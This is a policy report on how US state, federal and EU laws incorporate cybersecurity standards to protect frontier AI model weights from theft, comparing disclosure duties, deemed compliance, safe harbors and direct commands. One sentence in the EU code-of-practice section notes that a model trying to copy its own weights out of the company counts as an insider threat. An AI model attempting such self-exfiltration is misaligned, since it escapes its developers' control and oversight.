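# Incorporating cybersecurity standards by reference into frontier AI law

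## What it means for a law to incorporate a security standard

Lawmakers incorporate an outside document by reference when they give it legal effect by naming it in a law instead of reprinting it. Fire codes, pipeline rules and aviation rules all depend on this technique. In the last few years, legislators in the European Union and several American states have begun to ask frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to protect those models from theft. Specifying the protections is hard, and long documents about computer security already exist, so citing one is an obvious shortcut. How well this works depends on which document lawmakers choose, who wrote it, what kind of law cites it, and what happens when the document changes.

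### Model weights and the case for protecting them

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that each weight sets how much one piece of data influences the next step of a calculation. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model makes fewer errors. *California SB 53* (2025) similarly defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" of a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. Illinois used the same words a year later.

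The reason for singling out this file is that training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, cited a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The weights are the product of that training. A thief who has them needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights themselves. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

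Most of the political argument concerns China. Lohn (2026), testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argued that stealing weights, algorithms or chips would help Beijing by strengthening Chinese industry and undercutting American markets and influence. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) published a letter asking AI companies whether they believe they can robustly secure their weights. Defense One (2026) reported that in July former officials urged the House Intelligence Committee to put more intelligence resources into protecting these companies from espionage.

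These arguments are mostly about motive, and there is less public evidence of actual losses. In 2024, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The public record probably understates the problem, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-end state operations they knew of had never become public. Still, legislators who want to protect model weights must for now rely more on predictions of theft than on known cases.

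A weight-security standard also may not cover threats related to weight theft. In 2026 unauthorized users reportedly got into Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, through a vendor's systems. The Office of Representative Latta pointed out in a letter that this was not weight theft, because the intruders used the model but did not take the weights. In adversarial distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of the victim's model, without needing access to the weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes this as a way around the companies' existing defenses.

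Legislators have so far written the duty in general terms. The European Commission's copy of *Recital 115* to the EU's AI Act (a recital explains a law's purpose and does not itself impose duties) calls for adequate cybersecurity around the riskiest general-purpose models, mentions leakage and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. California's statute applies to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among much else, its cybersecurity practices for keeping insiders and outsiders from modifying or transferring unreleased weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the same duty from January 1, 2028. ("Unreleased" matters: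 once a developer has put a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download, there is nothing left to keep secret.)

Neither state's weight-security clause names a standard. Both statutes require the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This requirement is weaker than incorporation by reference because the company, rather than the statute, chooses the standards and incorporates them. A reader could easily confuse the two because the wording is similar.

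### How incorporation by reference works

Suppose a city council passes an ordinance adopting the 2021 edition of NFPA 1, the fire code of the National Fire Protection Association, a private nonprofit. One clause, which Coglianese quotes as a sample in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, forbids open flames inside a crop maze. The clause is only advice until the ordinance takes effect. After that, a farmer who hangs oil lanterns in a corn maze is breaking city law, even though no council member wrote the clause, perhaps none of them read it, and the ordinance itself contains nothing about mazes.

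American federal agencies do the same thing by a more formal route, which Bremer describes in *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law*. Normally an agency must publish its rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and cannot enforce an unpublished rule against anyone who lacked actual notice of it. In 1966 Congress made an exception. The law treats outside material as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register approves. The agency then prints only a citation, giving the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and the full text binds regulated companies as part of the rule. By January 2018 federal regulations contained more than 17,000 such references to private standards. Agencies also incorporate documents that are not standards. The Federal Aviation Administration,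 for example, incorporates the repair instructions in aircraft makers' manuals.

Lawmakers usually incorporate a security standard to draw on outside expertise, which is a strong reason in the case of model weights. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing them, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and found that even some senior security specialists did not know of certain tools or assumed they were infeasible. A legislative committee writing its own standard is unlikely to do better. Incorporation also saves money, because the standards body has already paid for the drafting, often by selling copies of its standards. It can make requirements more consistent as well. A company that operates in ten jurisdictions would rather meet one standard than ten, and the public also benefits, since RAND warned that without a shared standard, organizations can reach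 "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires.

Incorporation by reference has drawn the same objections since it was first used. When a private body writes the text, unelected people may end up making law. Businesses that control a standards body can shape its rules to their own advantage, a risk that Coglianese calls private regulatory capture. Anyone who wants to know what the law requires may have to buy a copy from a private publisher or travel to a reading room in Washington, as Bremer describes. A standard that was sound when adopted can become outdated as attackers improve their methods. A standard written for other systems may fit badly, so a company can meet every requirement and still be easy to steal from.

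### What the reference can point at

People in this debate use "standard" for documents that serve different purposes. A security rule requiring two people to approve any access to a model's weights illustrates the difference.

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It describes a great many controls, including two-person approval, but somebody still has to decide which ones apply to a given system. A law that only requires developers to "comply with SP 800-53" therefore leaves open most of what a developer would want to know.

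ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard. It mainly regulates how a company's managers assess security risks, choose measures, assign responsibility and check the results. For example, a clause that Coglianese quotes from ISO 14001, a related standard on environmental management, requires an organization to identify its training needs and ensure that relevant staff receive "appropriate training", but the organization decides what is appropriate. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a developer could similarly decide against two-person approval if it judged the risk small and recorded its reasons.

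RAND defines its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can withstand. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, an SL3 system can likely stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and an SL5 system can withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states. Two-person approval first appears at SL3, the level that introduces protection against dishonest insiders. A law that named a level would therefore specify both a result, protection against a certain class of thief, and the measures RAND's experts thought were the minimum for achieving it. One SL3 measure is to implement NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent", so a law that incorporated RAND's text would also bring in the references within it. RAND also warned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

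A certificate is an auditor's statement that a company met the requirements of a named standard at the time of the audit, within the part of the business the audit covered. A developer can hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its offices and customer database but not the computers that store its model weights. A statute that requires a certificate as a way to protect the weights therefore needs to specify what the certificate must cover.

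The standards also come from different kinds of organizations. NIST is an agency within the Department of Commerce. It publishes its documents free of charge, and Congress can give it instructions. ISO and the IEC are private international bodies whose members are national organizations. They sell their standards, and no single legislature controls what goes into the next edition. RAND is a research institute. It based its security levels on reading and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and the researchers reconciled their views as best they could, without the formal vote that ISO uses to approve a text. The researchers expected the benchmarks to need correction over time, but RAND has no duty to keep them current for legislatures. Industry groups that publish best practices are in a similar position, with the added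 problem that their members are the companies the law would regulate.

RAND's security levels address the theft of model weights far more directly than a general catalog does. But a legislature that adopts a text also inherits the arrangements for updating it, and these are much weaker for a research report than for a catalog that an agency maintains.

### Where the reference can sit

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under power a statute gives it. Guidance is an agency's explanation of how it reads the law, or its recommendation of good practice, and departing from it does not ordinarily break the law by itself. Any of the three can refer to a security standard. A statute usually has the most authority but is the hardest to amend, while an agency can rewrite its guidance comparatively quickly.

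The layers can also combine, as they do in California's statute, though for incident reports rather than weight security. The statute requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, a category that covers theft of weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. It allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then declare that it will comply by following the federal document. After that, following the document satisfies the state's reporting duty, and failing to follow it violates state law, even if the document is guidance that isn't binding under federal law.

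The Illinois General Assembly adopted a broader version of California's mechanism. The Illinois Act has a state agency designate the federal document on its website and does not mention a regulation. A developer that opts in is treated as complying with the whole Act to the extent that it meets the federal document. Under that wording, meeting the federal document could also satisfy the duty about model weights, if a qualifying document ever covered them. Unlike California, Illinois also requires the designated document to mandate independent audits.

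The drafters of any kind of law that refers to an outside document have to decide which version they mean. A static reference adopts one fixed edition, so the duty stays the same until lawmakers amend the reference. A dynamic reference adopts the document and its later revisions, so the duty changes whenever the document does. The city that adopted the 2021 fire code made a static reference. If the council had written "the current edition" instead, the fire association's next revision would have changed what the farmer may hang in the maze without another council vote.

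## How much legal force a reference carries in US law

Depending on how lawmakers word a citation to NIST SP 800-53, a developer may be free to ignore the standard or may face a fine for every day it falls short. American lawmakers have used or proposed roughly five forms of reference. They can require developers to disclose how they use standards, tell an agency to draw on standards when it writes rules, treat a developer that follows a standard as complying with the law, give such a developer a defense against liability, or order developers to implement the standard. A direct order is clearly the strongest form, and a disclosure duty is usually the weakest. The others are harder to rank, partly because an agency that only has to draw on a standard may still write a very strict rule.

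### Disclosing how a company uses standards

The frameworks that California and Illinois require are a form of disclosure, and New York also requires disclosure. Its RAISE Act makes developers disclose how they "handle" incorporating outside standards, according to *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of state AI laws for the Future of Privacy Forum.

None of these laws names a security standard. The Illinois General Assembly listed ten topics that the framework must cover, with standards first and weight security seventh, and did not connect the two. A developer could cover both by explaining that it follows an international standard on risk assessment and describing its weight security without mentioning any standard. It could probably also report that it uses no standards. Fryc describes the California duty as one to disclose "whether and to what extent" developers incorporate standards,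 which would allow a developer to answer that it incorporates none.

California's bill became less demanding in one respect as it moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that an earlier draft required developers to publish a protocol describing, among other things, their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of topics. The summaries first mention national and international standards in the revision that made this change.

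These laws get most of their force from a separate requirement that developers follow the frameworks they publish. In Illinois, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Suppose a developer writes that it applies the two-person approval control in SP 800-53 to all unreleased weights. The statute does not itself require that control, but the developer would now break state law by letting one engineer open the weights file alone. A competitor that writes "we maintain access controls appropriate to the risk" has promised so little that the Attorney General would struggle to show it broke its word. A company that wants to limit its legal exposure therefore has a reason to write vaguely.

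A developer can also withdraw a commitment in its framework. When it makes a material change, Illinois law requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but no agency has to approve the change. The developer may redact details from the published version to protect its own cybersecurity. This is sensible because attackers could use those details, but outsiders may then be unable to tell which controls the company has committed to. The fines are also small for companies of this size. Even for a developer right at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

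Disclosure has nevertheless become the usual approach to frontier AI in general. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on having developers implement and publish safety frameworks, at a time when the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Fryc found frontier-model bills in several states that would also require the framework to incorporate outside standards. Those bills also use general phrases such as "industry-consensus best practices" and do not name NIST or ISO documents, so the developer would still choose which standards to use.

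### Telling an agency to draw on a standard

Congress came closer to naming a standard for model weights in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must draw "to the maximum extent feasible" on existing cybersecurity documents, "including the NIST Special Publication 800 series", which includes SP 800-53 and SP 800-171. It must also build on the department's existing certification program for contractors. The Secretary must then amend the procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to implement the framework.

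The section expressly covers model weights, along with source code, training data and the details of training methods. It applies only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host an AI system under an agreement with the department. But it could affect more than purely military products. If a developer sells the department the same model it sells to everyone else, there may be only one set of weights, and the company would presumably have to protect it to the department's standard wherever it keeps copies.

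A clause on "extreme security risks" requires the framework to give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest cyber threat actors most. The framework's strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a legal category that includes the computers the government uses for intelligence work and for commanding troops. Congress thus used the NIST series as a source of measures and national security systems as the benchmark for how much protection those measures should provide together. This is a better design than citing a catalog alone, because the Secretary cannot satisfy it by picking a few easy controls.

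Congress also gave the Secretary reasons to limit the requirements. They must be narrowly tailored "to the extent practicable", and the Secretary must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. Because the text includes "feasible" and "practicable", a Secretary who read the NIST documents and used little of them could argue that this satisfied the law.

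The section sets no deadline for the framework or the procurement rule. Its only deadline is for the Secretary's update to the congressional defense committees on implementation, which was due within 180 days of enactment, or by June 16, 2026. The Secretary does not have to publish that update. The Secretary must draw on NIST documents, but contractors have no new duty under the section until the department puts one into its rules or contracts.

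### Treating a developer as compliant

A legislature can also impose a duty and provide that anyone who follows a specified outside document has met it. This is called deemed compliance. The broadest version for frontier developers is in an Illinois law that lets them opt in to a designated federal document. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, as Nee notes.

A federal document qualifies only if its rules for reporting safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, though the reports need not go to Illinois. It must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act's, and require comparable independent audits. Some of these requirements may be coming. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety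 auditors by December 31. An audit requirement alone would not be enough, because the document must also cover incident reporting.

None of the conditions mentions the security of model weights, but the deeming may still cover the duty to secure them. It applies "to the extent that the frontier developer meets the standards of" the federal document. Read literally, this makes compliance depend on how fully the developer follows the federal document, not on how much of the Illinois Act that document covers. On this reading, a developer that fully met a federal document containing nothing about weights would still count as meeting Illinois's duty on weights. A court might well prefer a narrower reading, since the requirement of substantial equivalence suggests that legislators expected the two sets of rules to match. They could have avoided the doubt by adding weight security to the list of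 conditions.

A developer that opts in and then fails to follow the federal document violates the Illinois Act. But the Act's section on fines lists the failures that carry a fine, such as missing an audit or departing from the company's own framework, and does not include this one. The Attorney General may therefore be unable to fine the developer unless the lapse also counts as one of the listed failures.

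California's counterpart avoids the problem of overreach, because it covers only incident reports and leaves the duty on weight security in place.

Both states limit designation to federal documents, so neither could designate ISO/IEC 27001 or RAND's security levels directly. A Washington State bill, HB 2157, would name standards directly. Fryc reports that the bill would presume a company conforms if it follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, or ISO 42001, which covers AI management much as ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. The EU's presumption of conformity is based on a similar idea.

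### Offering a safe harbor

A safe harbor shields a company from some of the consequences of breaking the law or injuring someone if it was following a recognized standard. Texas adopted one in its AI act. According to Fryc, developers and deployers (the businesses that put an AI system to use) have an affirmative defense if they comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another nationally or internationally recognized framework for managing AI risk. The defendant has to raise and prove an affirmative defense.

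Colorado's 2024 AI act, the first American AI statute to name its standards, originally used them in both a requirement and a safe harbor. Deployers had to run a risk management program aligned with the NIST framework, ISO 42001 or a comparable framework, and both developers and deployers had a defense if they followed one. Fryc reports that a state working group soon removed the external standards from its proposed revision of the act. That is a warning for anyone drafting a similar clause for model weights.

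The Texas and Colorado clauses would do little to protect model weights, even if other states copied them, because the documents they name cover AI risk management in general. A company could follow either document conscientiously and still store its weights where a single dishonest administrator could copy them. Ohio's safe harbor for data breaches is a closer fit because it names security frameworks.

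A safe harbor also motivates a company only if it expects to be liable without one. When someone steals model weights, the developer is the immediate victim. The likely plaintiffs would be people whom the thief or the thief's customers later harmed with the stolen model, and they would have to show that the developer's poor security led to their injury even though other people's crimes came in between. If developers think such suits are unlikely to succeed, protection against them won't persuade developers to spend much on security. A legislature that wants a safe harbor to improve weight security probably has to create the liability first.

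Fryc describes bills under consideration in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that set stricter conditions for legal protection. They would shield a developer from product liability suits only if it tests and audits its system in line with industry best practices and sends the state attorney general a data sheet. The data sheet would include the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Similar legislation for weight security could make the shield depend on evidence that the controls work, such as the results of an attempted break-in.

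### Ordering developers to implement a standard

The clearest direct command on securing model weights is in a bill that never passed, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616. Mitt Romney introduced it with four other senators on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. It would have covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that California and Illinois later used.

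Section 7 instructed the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with the National Security Agency, NIST and a new office in the Commerce Department, to "develop or identify cybersecurity standards" for safeguarding model weights. Section 8 required developers to implement those standards and report on their progress. Anyone who failed to comply faced a fine of up to $1 million a day. A developer that ignored the standards for 30 days could have owed $30 million, compared with Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

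The bill did not name a standard either. The word "identify" would have let CISA choose SP 800-53 or another existing document, and the duty to implement would then have made that choice binding. A bad choice would have been easier to correct than one written into the statute, but Congress would have voted without knowing what it was requiring. The bill set one-year deadlines for standards on red-teaming and on checking foreign customers' identities but none for the standards on weights, and developers would have had nothing to implement until CISA acted.

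The executive branch has also tried mandatory requirements. In January 2025, the Commerce Department attached security conditions to exports in its AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since rescinded. Fryc describes a New York bill, S 1169, that would require developers and deployers to adopt a risk management policy conforming to the NIST framework or another standard that the state's attorney general designates. Most of the other bills in Fryc's survey do not settle who decides whether a standard qualifies.

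### One control under all five forms

Suppose legislators want to use the two-person approval control in SP 800-53 to protect unreleased weights. An administrator at a frontier developer, working alone, copies the weights and sells them, and a regulator investigates. The table gives a simple draft of the law in each form, without the definitions and edition date that a real statute would need.

| Form | Sample wording | What the regulator must prove |
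|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A developer shall publish and follow a framework describing how it uses SP 800-53 to protect unreleased weights. | The framework was missing or misleading, or it promised two-person approval and the developer did not apply it. |
| Drawing on a standard | The agency shall issue rules for protecting unreleased weights, drawing on SP 800-53 where feasible. | A rule in force required two-person approval, and the developer did not apply it. |
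| Deemed compliance | A developer shall take reasonable measures to protect unreleased weights. Applying the two-person approval control in SP 800-53 counts as reasonable. | The developer did not apply the control, and the measures it did take were unreasonable. |
| Safe harbor | A developer shall take reasonable measures to protect unreleased weights. A developer that proves it applied the two-person approval control in SP 800-53 owes no penalty. | The developer's measures were unreasonable. The developer, which has no proof of two-person approval, cannot use the defense. |
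| Direct command | A developer shall apply the two-person approval control in SP 800-53 to unreleased weights. | The developer did not apply the control. |

Under the direct command, the regulator wins easily because it has to prove only one fact, which it should be able to do from access logs. It could have brought the same case before the theft. Under deemed compliance or the safe harbor, it has to persuade a court that the developer's measures were unreasonable, and the developer will bring experts to testify that many respectable companies let a trusted administrator work alone. Under disclosure, the outcome depends on what the company chose to publish.

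The result changes if the developer did require two-person approval and the thief bribed both people. Under the direct command, the developer has complied and owes nothing, even if its other defenses were terrible. Deemed compliance protects it just as well. Under a bare duty to take reasonable measures, a regulator could still argue that a company holding one of the world's most valuable files should have made bulk copying physically difficult. Naming a standard therefore makes it easier to punish a developer that falls below it, but also helps shield one that meets the standard and is careless in other ways. Legislators can avoid this by keeping the general duty alongside the named control, though developers would then lose some of the certainty that attracts them to a named standard.

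### Whether stronger references are worth it

The best argument for a command is that weight theft cannot be undone. A regulator that has to wait for a theft, or for a broken promise to come to light, acts after the weights have been copied. A command also corrects a mismatch of incentives, because a developer has good reason to protect its own investment but less reason to pay to prevent the harm a stolen copy might do to others. Finally, a command removes the advantage that disclosure laws give developers that make vague commitments, because every developer has the same specific duty whatever it has published.

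Opponents can reply that a binding list of controls may be expensive without being effective. If the list doesn't address the methods a capable state would use, developers will spend money and staff time proving compliance and still be vulnerable to those methods. The cost also falls more heavily on smaller companies. Even the sponsors of the Senate bill worried about this, and included a statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants from the industry.

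A different objection is that stronger wording is unnecessary because courts already give voluntary standards legal weight. Fryc argues that such frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements". In negligence cases, judges look to industry standards to help decide how a reasonably careful company would have behaved. A South Carolina appeals court called such evidence "often highly probative", and a federal court in Florida admitted advisory guidelines as evidence but noted that they are not conclusive. Following a standard does not always protect a defendant. Fryc cites a Tennessee case over punitive damages in which a company had met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it. A developer that passed its audits while its own security team was warning that the weights were easy to steal could be in a similar position.

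This is a fair description of product liability, but it is less convincing for weight theft. Courts only apply these principles when somebody sues, and people harmed by a stolen model would have trouble tracing their injury to the developer. The Illinois Act does not let private people sue over violations, although it does not affect their rights under other laws. So far, negligence law looks like a weak substitute for a regulator who can inspect a company and enforce a rule.

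The case for a direct command seems stronger for weight security than for most other parts of AI safety, because inspectors can check whether a company requires two people to approve access much more easily than they can check whether a model is safe. But the case depends on finding controls that would stop the relevant thieves. A command to follow the wrong document could be worse than a disclosure duty, because a poorly protected company would then be officially in compliance.

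### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In their comparison of the three, Hashim and colleagues discuss safety standards for models but mention no cybersecurity standards. This matters because a standard for how a model behaves may not cover the computers that store its weights.

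The original version of the FRONTIER Act is the most useful on model weights. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues proposed it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) required large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining, among other topics, how they carry out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights" and how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches, best practices, frameworks and methods. The clause on widely accepted practices did not use the word "standards" or name any document.

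They did, however, give an Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for these frameworks, with a review every year. The regulations had to address every topic on the list, including weight security. The Under Secretary might have used this power to require particular controls from SP 800-53, or could have read it as a power to decide what the company's description must contain, which would have left the bill close to the California model. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

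The July text also improved on the state laws by counting any theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, as a critical safety incident, which would help a regulator enforce any security standard. The state laws require death or bodily injury, so a developer could have its most valuable model stolen without having to report a critical safety incident to either state.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing could be a powerful way to enforce a security standard, because the regulator could refuse a license to a company that fails to meet it. But a thief can take the weights while the developer is still testing the model before release, so a security condition that applied only at release would come too late.

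The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a direct command. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and that government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, would also gain power to limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. If Congress extended the safety standards to weight security, NIST, which publishes SP 800-53, would be well placed to decide which of that document's controls developers must apply. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

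## The European route through a code of practice and harmonized standards

The EU's AI Act requires companies to secure their most capable models but does not name a security standard. A company can show that its security is good enough by following a code of practice, written by independent experts at the Commission's invitation, and in future perhaps by following a harmonized standard. Following either is voluntary, so in that sense the EU binds developers without incorporating anything by reference. The strength of the obligation depends on what the Commission can do to a company that signs the code and then ignores part of it.

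### From a general duty to proof of compliance

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*) requires a provider, meaning a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this category.

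"Adequate" could mean many things, so Article 55(2) sets out how a provider can prove compliance. A provider may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published" (Springlex, 2024). Under Article 40, a harmonized standard starts with a request from the Commission to the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC. Their committees draft and vote on a text, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Once it is cited, a provider that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity. The Commission could in principle still prove that the provider's security was inadequate, but it would be arguing against a standard it had requested and cited.

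The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". A provider that followed a standard on testing models for dangerous abilities would therefore not be presumed to meet its obligations on securing model weights. This wording avoids the overreach in the Illinois opt-in.

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the code of practice until a harmonized standard is published. If the first standard covers risk assessment but not cybersecurity, a literal reading would stop providers from relying on the code for anything, including security. It makes more sense to read the clause as ending reliance only for the obligations the new standard covers, but the Act does not say so.

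A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act doesn't list any. The provider could submit an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a list of SP 800-53 controls or an outside team's finding that it meets one of RAND's security levels, but none of these would give it a presumption of conformity. It would have to explain from first principles why its security is adequate, and officials would probably compare that security with what the code requires.

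If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 of the Act, as enacted in 2024, lets the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications. The Commission may do so only if it has already requested a harmonized standard and the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline or produced something unsuitable. Even then, it may act only if no suitable standard has been cited in the Official Journal and it expects no such citation within a reasonable time. A provider that follows the common specifications gains the same presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so they are harder to ignore than the code.

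### The missing standard

No harmonized standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, and there is no clear sign that the Commission has formally requested one. In 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems (such as software that screens job applicants), which the Act regulates separately. If the Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, it cannot use the fallback in Article 41 for them.

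The code's drafters expected a standard to eventually replace it. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., March 2025) described the code as a possible "bridge" to a harmonized standard. The final version is more tentative, containing only a recital in which signatories recognize that they "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that those standards cover the code's provisions.

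The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament voted on June 16 to postpone parts of the Act so that the necessary standards could be ready. Some rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 and others from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission still began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. The code probably helped, because providers already had a detailed text to work from.

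### What signatories promise

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its security promises in Commitment 6 of the safety and security chapter. Signatories agree to protect a model throughout its life cycle, until they publish its weights for download or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

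Each signatory first writes a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and the goal must take account of the models' current and likely future capabilities. The code does not explicitly require the goal to cover foreign intelligence services. A developer that has publicly warned of state espionage would find it awkward to claim that it doesn't expect any, but a less outspoken company has more room to set an easy goal.

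The signatory then has to implement measures that meet its goal, including those listed in an appendix. Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with one or more measures. To account for every copy of the weights, for example, the signatory keeps a secure register of all the devices and locations that store them. To prevent unauthorized copying, it controls access to those devices and sets alerts for copying to any device it does not manage. It encrypts stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to store keys securely. It checks at least every six months which people and programs have access. The measures against insider threats include background checks and training. They also include isolating the model, because the code counts a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as an insider threat.

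A signatory can depart from a listed measure if it achieves the same objective another way. For instance, a company with custom-built servers could keep its encryption keys on different hardware. Signatories can also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. Other qualifications are looser. Signatories have to use confidential computing, which keeps weights shielded inside the processor while the model runs, only "as appropriate". The objective behind independent security reviews applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a developer with a large security team could argue that it needs no outside reviewer.

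The list does not include two-person approval. The closest entries are instructions to authorize only the people who need access and to limit how many have direct access to the weights. A developer could follow both and still let one trusted administrator copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

The reporting duties are stricter than those in the American disclosure laws. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory prepares a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report states the Security Goal, describes every security measure, explains how the measures meet the goal and justifies any alternatives to the listed ones. The AI Office sees the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them.

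The report is due only when the model reaches the market, though, and by then the finished weights may have been on the company's servers, at risk of theft, for months. The AI Office can allow a signatory acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report. The signatory submits its general safety and security framework earlier, but it needs only a high-level description of the signatory's measures.

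### How SL3 came and went

The final code is less demanding than an earlier draft about which attackers a developer must stop. Three drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed on July 10, 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). The third draft would have committed signatories to meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders.

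Oliver and colleagues explained that they adopted "an outcome-based approach" because companies and others had complained that the second draft was too prescriptive about security measures. The third draft fixed the SL3 goal, gave signatories more freedom over how to reach it, and presented specific measures as "illustrative examples".

That draft also came close to incorporating several other documents by reference. It required that signatories' general security practices "accord with" up-to-date standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST SP 800-53. For some topics, it cited individual SP 800-53 controls, including those on red-team exercises and personnel screening. The final security commitment and its appendix name none of these documents. The final code mentions RAND's report only in the reporting duties, as an example of guidance against which a signatory can describe its security.

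| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Well-resourced groups that do not work for a state, and insiders, to at least SL3 or equivalent | Those in the signatory's own goal, which must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers |
| Listed measures | Illustrative examples | Expected by default, unless the signatory achieves the same objective in another way |
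| Stronger attackers | SL4 or equivalent, if the signatory reasonably foresees attacks by the more capable adversaries that RAND links to that level | No named level |
| Outside standards | Measures must accord with current standards, with examples named | The signatory reports how far its measures align with relevant standards or guidance |
| Assets named | Unreleased weights, algorithmic insights, training data and training code | Models and their physical infrastructure |

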